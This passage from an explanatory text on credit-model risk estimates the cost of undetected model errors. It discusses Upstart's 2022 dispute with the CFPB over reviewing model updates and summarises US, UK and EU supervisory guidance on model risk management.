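If a lender lends $L$ a month, takes $T$ months to notice an error and loses a share $\ell$ of each loan in the meantime, the error costs about

$$L \times T \times \ell$$

Nobody can know $\ell$ for economic conditions that haven't occurred yet, but the lender controls how much it lends and can influence how soon it notices a problem.

Cutting lending helps less than one might expect because a lender with fewer loans takes longer to notice a problem. The table uses the detection times calculated earlier for a doubled default rate and assumes a 5% loss on each $10,000 loan.

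| Loans a month | Lent a month | Months to notice | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $2 million | about 36 | $3.6 million |
| 1,000 | $10 million | 10 | $5 million |
| 10,000 | $100 million | 4 | $20 million |

Lending 50 times as much multiplies the cost of the error by only about five and a half. A fixed limit is still valuable because it holds even when the monitoring fails, but it can't protect loans already made, which were most of the problem in March 2020.

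A limit on growth would have helped far more during Upstart's rapid expansion in 2021. But it would mainly have benefited the investors who bought the loans, so Upstart had little financial reason to impose one.

Before a full launch, a lender can make a small test batch of loans and see how they perform. First missed payments show up within about two months, so a batch from early 2022 could have revealed trouble by the spring. A batch from early 2021 would have misled the lender, because borrowers were repaying with help from the largest stimulus payments and the lender would have taken the good results as a reason to expand.

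Overlays can add information that is missing from past loan data. In spring 2021, the end date of the extra unemployment benefits was public, and three-year loans made that month would outlast the benefits by years. Raising every new applicant's estimated odds of default by 50% would have been crude, but it would have moved the estimates in the right direction. In spring 2020, staff would probably have raised the odds too, and that would have been a mistake. Overlays also require managers who are willing to use them, and in 2025 Girouard said that Upstart didn't overrule its model.

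Finally, a lender can switch to a simpler rule when conditions look strange. The credit evidence mostly doesn't support this as the safe choice, although the straight line in the earthquake example seems to. Simple credit models were no better calibrated than learned ones, and in Gambacorta and colleagues' study, a lender that switched to a scorecard after the shock would also have lost ranking accuracy when it was most valuable.

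A better fallback would use the model's ranking of applicants but not its predicted default probabilities. The lender could, for example, fund only the safest third of applicants, lend them smaller amounts and price the loans as if the default rate had doubled. This would have limited losses on loans made in late 2021 and 2022, but in 2020 it would have turned away many people who would have repaid, harming both them and the lender.

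### Upstart's 2022 dispute over reviewing model changes

A lender can try to fix a model's errors quickly instead of guarding against them. In its 2021 letter, Upstart argued that frequently updated models adapt more readily to a changing economy than static ones. But someone has to take the time to check the updates.

The CFPB gave Upstart a no-action letter in 2017 and a second one in November 2020. The second letter protected the company from charges that its underwriting algorithm broke fair-lending law. In return, Upstart had to notify the agency before making significant changes to the model. On 13 April 2022, Upstart gave notice that it intended to add a significant number of new variables. The CFPB wanted enough time to evaluate them rigorously, but Upstart asked to end the letter instead. The CFPB terminated it in June, so the company could change its model without the agency's review.

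Both delaying the update and releasing a harmful one could lose money. Upstart's partner banks lent $11.8 billion in 2021, or about $1 billion a month. If new loans were falling four percentage points a year short of their target return, each month of waiting would have reduced first-year returns by about $40 million. That assumes the new variables would have fixed the problem, and Upstart hasn't published results for the loans it made immediately after adding them. A harmful update would have lost as much for each month that nobody noticed it. Upstart had told regulators that when a model underperforms, it can be hard at first to tell whether borrowers, the economy or competitors are responsible.

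The CFPB was also reviewing Upstart's model for discrimination, with good reason, since new variables can act as stand-ins for race or sex. But the model could have passed that review and still underestimated defaults for everyone.

Some of the conflict comes from treating all model updates alike. A reviewer can check a new intercept in a logistic regression in an afternoon, because it doesn't change how the model ranks applicants. Adding many new variables can change that ranking, and therefore who gets a loan. A regulator could let lenders update the intercept immediately but require a review before they add many variables.

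### What supervisors require

For fifteen years the main American text on this subject was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies told banks to test models under varied market conditions, including scenarios "outside the range of ordinary expectations", and to try extreme inputs to find where a model stops working. They recommended limits on a model's use and deliberately cautious estimates, because validation can't remove all the risk. They also warned that users may think a model safe "simply because outcomes from model-based decisions appear favorable", which was the danger in 2021.

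On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still includes out-of-time tests, comparisons of predictions with outcomes, and monitoring for changes in customers or market conditions. The agencies dropped the passages about scenarios outside ordinary expectations and about extreme inputs. They also accept that a bank with an urgent need, such as a lender might have had in March 2020, may use a model before validating it if the bank limits the model's use or monitors it more closely.

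Banks don't have to follow the guidance, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The agencies aimed it mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In the accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models and said the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

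The size threshold matters because small lenders often use other companies' models. In 2021 Upstart told regulators that most of the roughly 20 institutions using its technology were small banks and credit unions. The agencies make an exception for smaller banks with unusually extensive or complex models. They also advise banks to validate and monitor models from outside suppliers, even if the supplier keeps its code and data secret. A small bank can compare a supplier's predictions with its own borrowers' repayments, but it would struggle to test how the model would perform in a hypothetical crisis.

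In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for AI, which it now calls "super intelligence". The framework covers credit decisions and fraud detection but mainly concerns generative AI and AI agents, which can act on their own. The April guidance still covers ordinary machine-learned credit models. The OCC suggests judging an AI system by the potential consequences of a failure rather than by its sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

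Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the framework, reports that banks may monitor for rare but harmful events as well as average performance, and may test how they would suspend a system and continue without it. These practices could apply to learned systems in many fields, since they don't depend on predicting how a system will behave in new conditions. But they work only where someone can stop the system and undo the harm. The OCC offers them as illustrations and imposes no new requirements.

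Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023, and the principles took effect in May 2024. They cover banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. They apply whatever technology a model uses and whoever built it, but they don't cover an online lender that isn't a bank. The PRA expects firms to test a model on data from varied economic conditions and on plausible scenarios in which the economy or the mix of customers changes. This approach is closer to the old American guidance than to the new.

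According to KPMG (2023), the PRA also expects firms whose models recalibrate themselves to assess the sum of the changes over a long enough period to see whether they need to intervene. Small changes compound, so a model that raises its default estimates by 2% every month has raised them by 27% after a year, though no single change would have caused alarm. The PRA also recognises overlays as an important tool. After its survey of banks in the pandemic, the Bank of England concluded that one-off validation wasn't enough and that banks needed to monitor and validate models more continuously. In October 2025 the PRA (2025) was still discussing with 21 firms how its principles should work for machine learning.

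The European Union's AI Act will impose binding duties on developers of high-risk systems, a category that includes systems for assessing individuals' creditworthiness but not those for detecting financial fraud. Developers will have to use training data suited to the setting in which the system will operate, maintain appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout its life, tell users about foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate, and monitor it once it is in use. The Act doesn't specifically require testing under economic conditions absent from the training data. It partly addresses the problem that divided Upstart and the CFPB by letting the developer of a system that keeps learning describe planned changes in the original assessment, so that making those changes later doesn't trigger a new one. The duties for credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026, but the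 EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.
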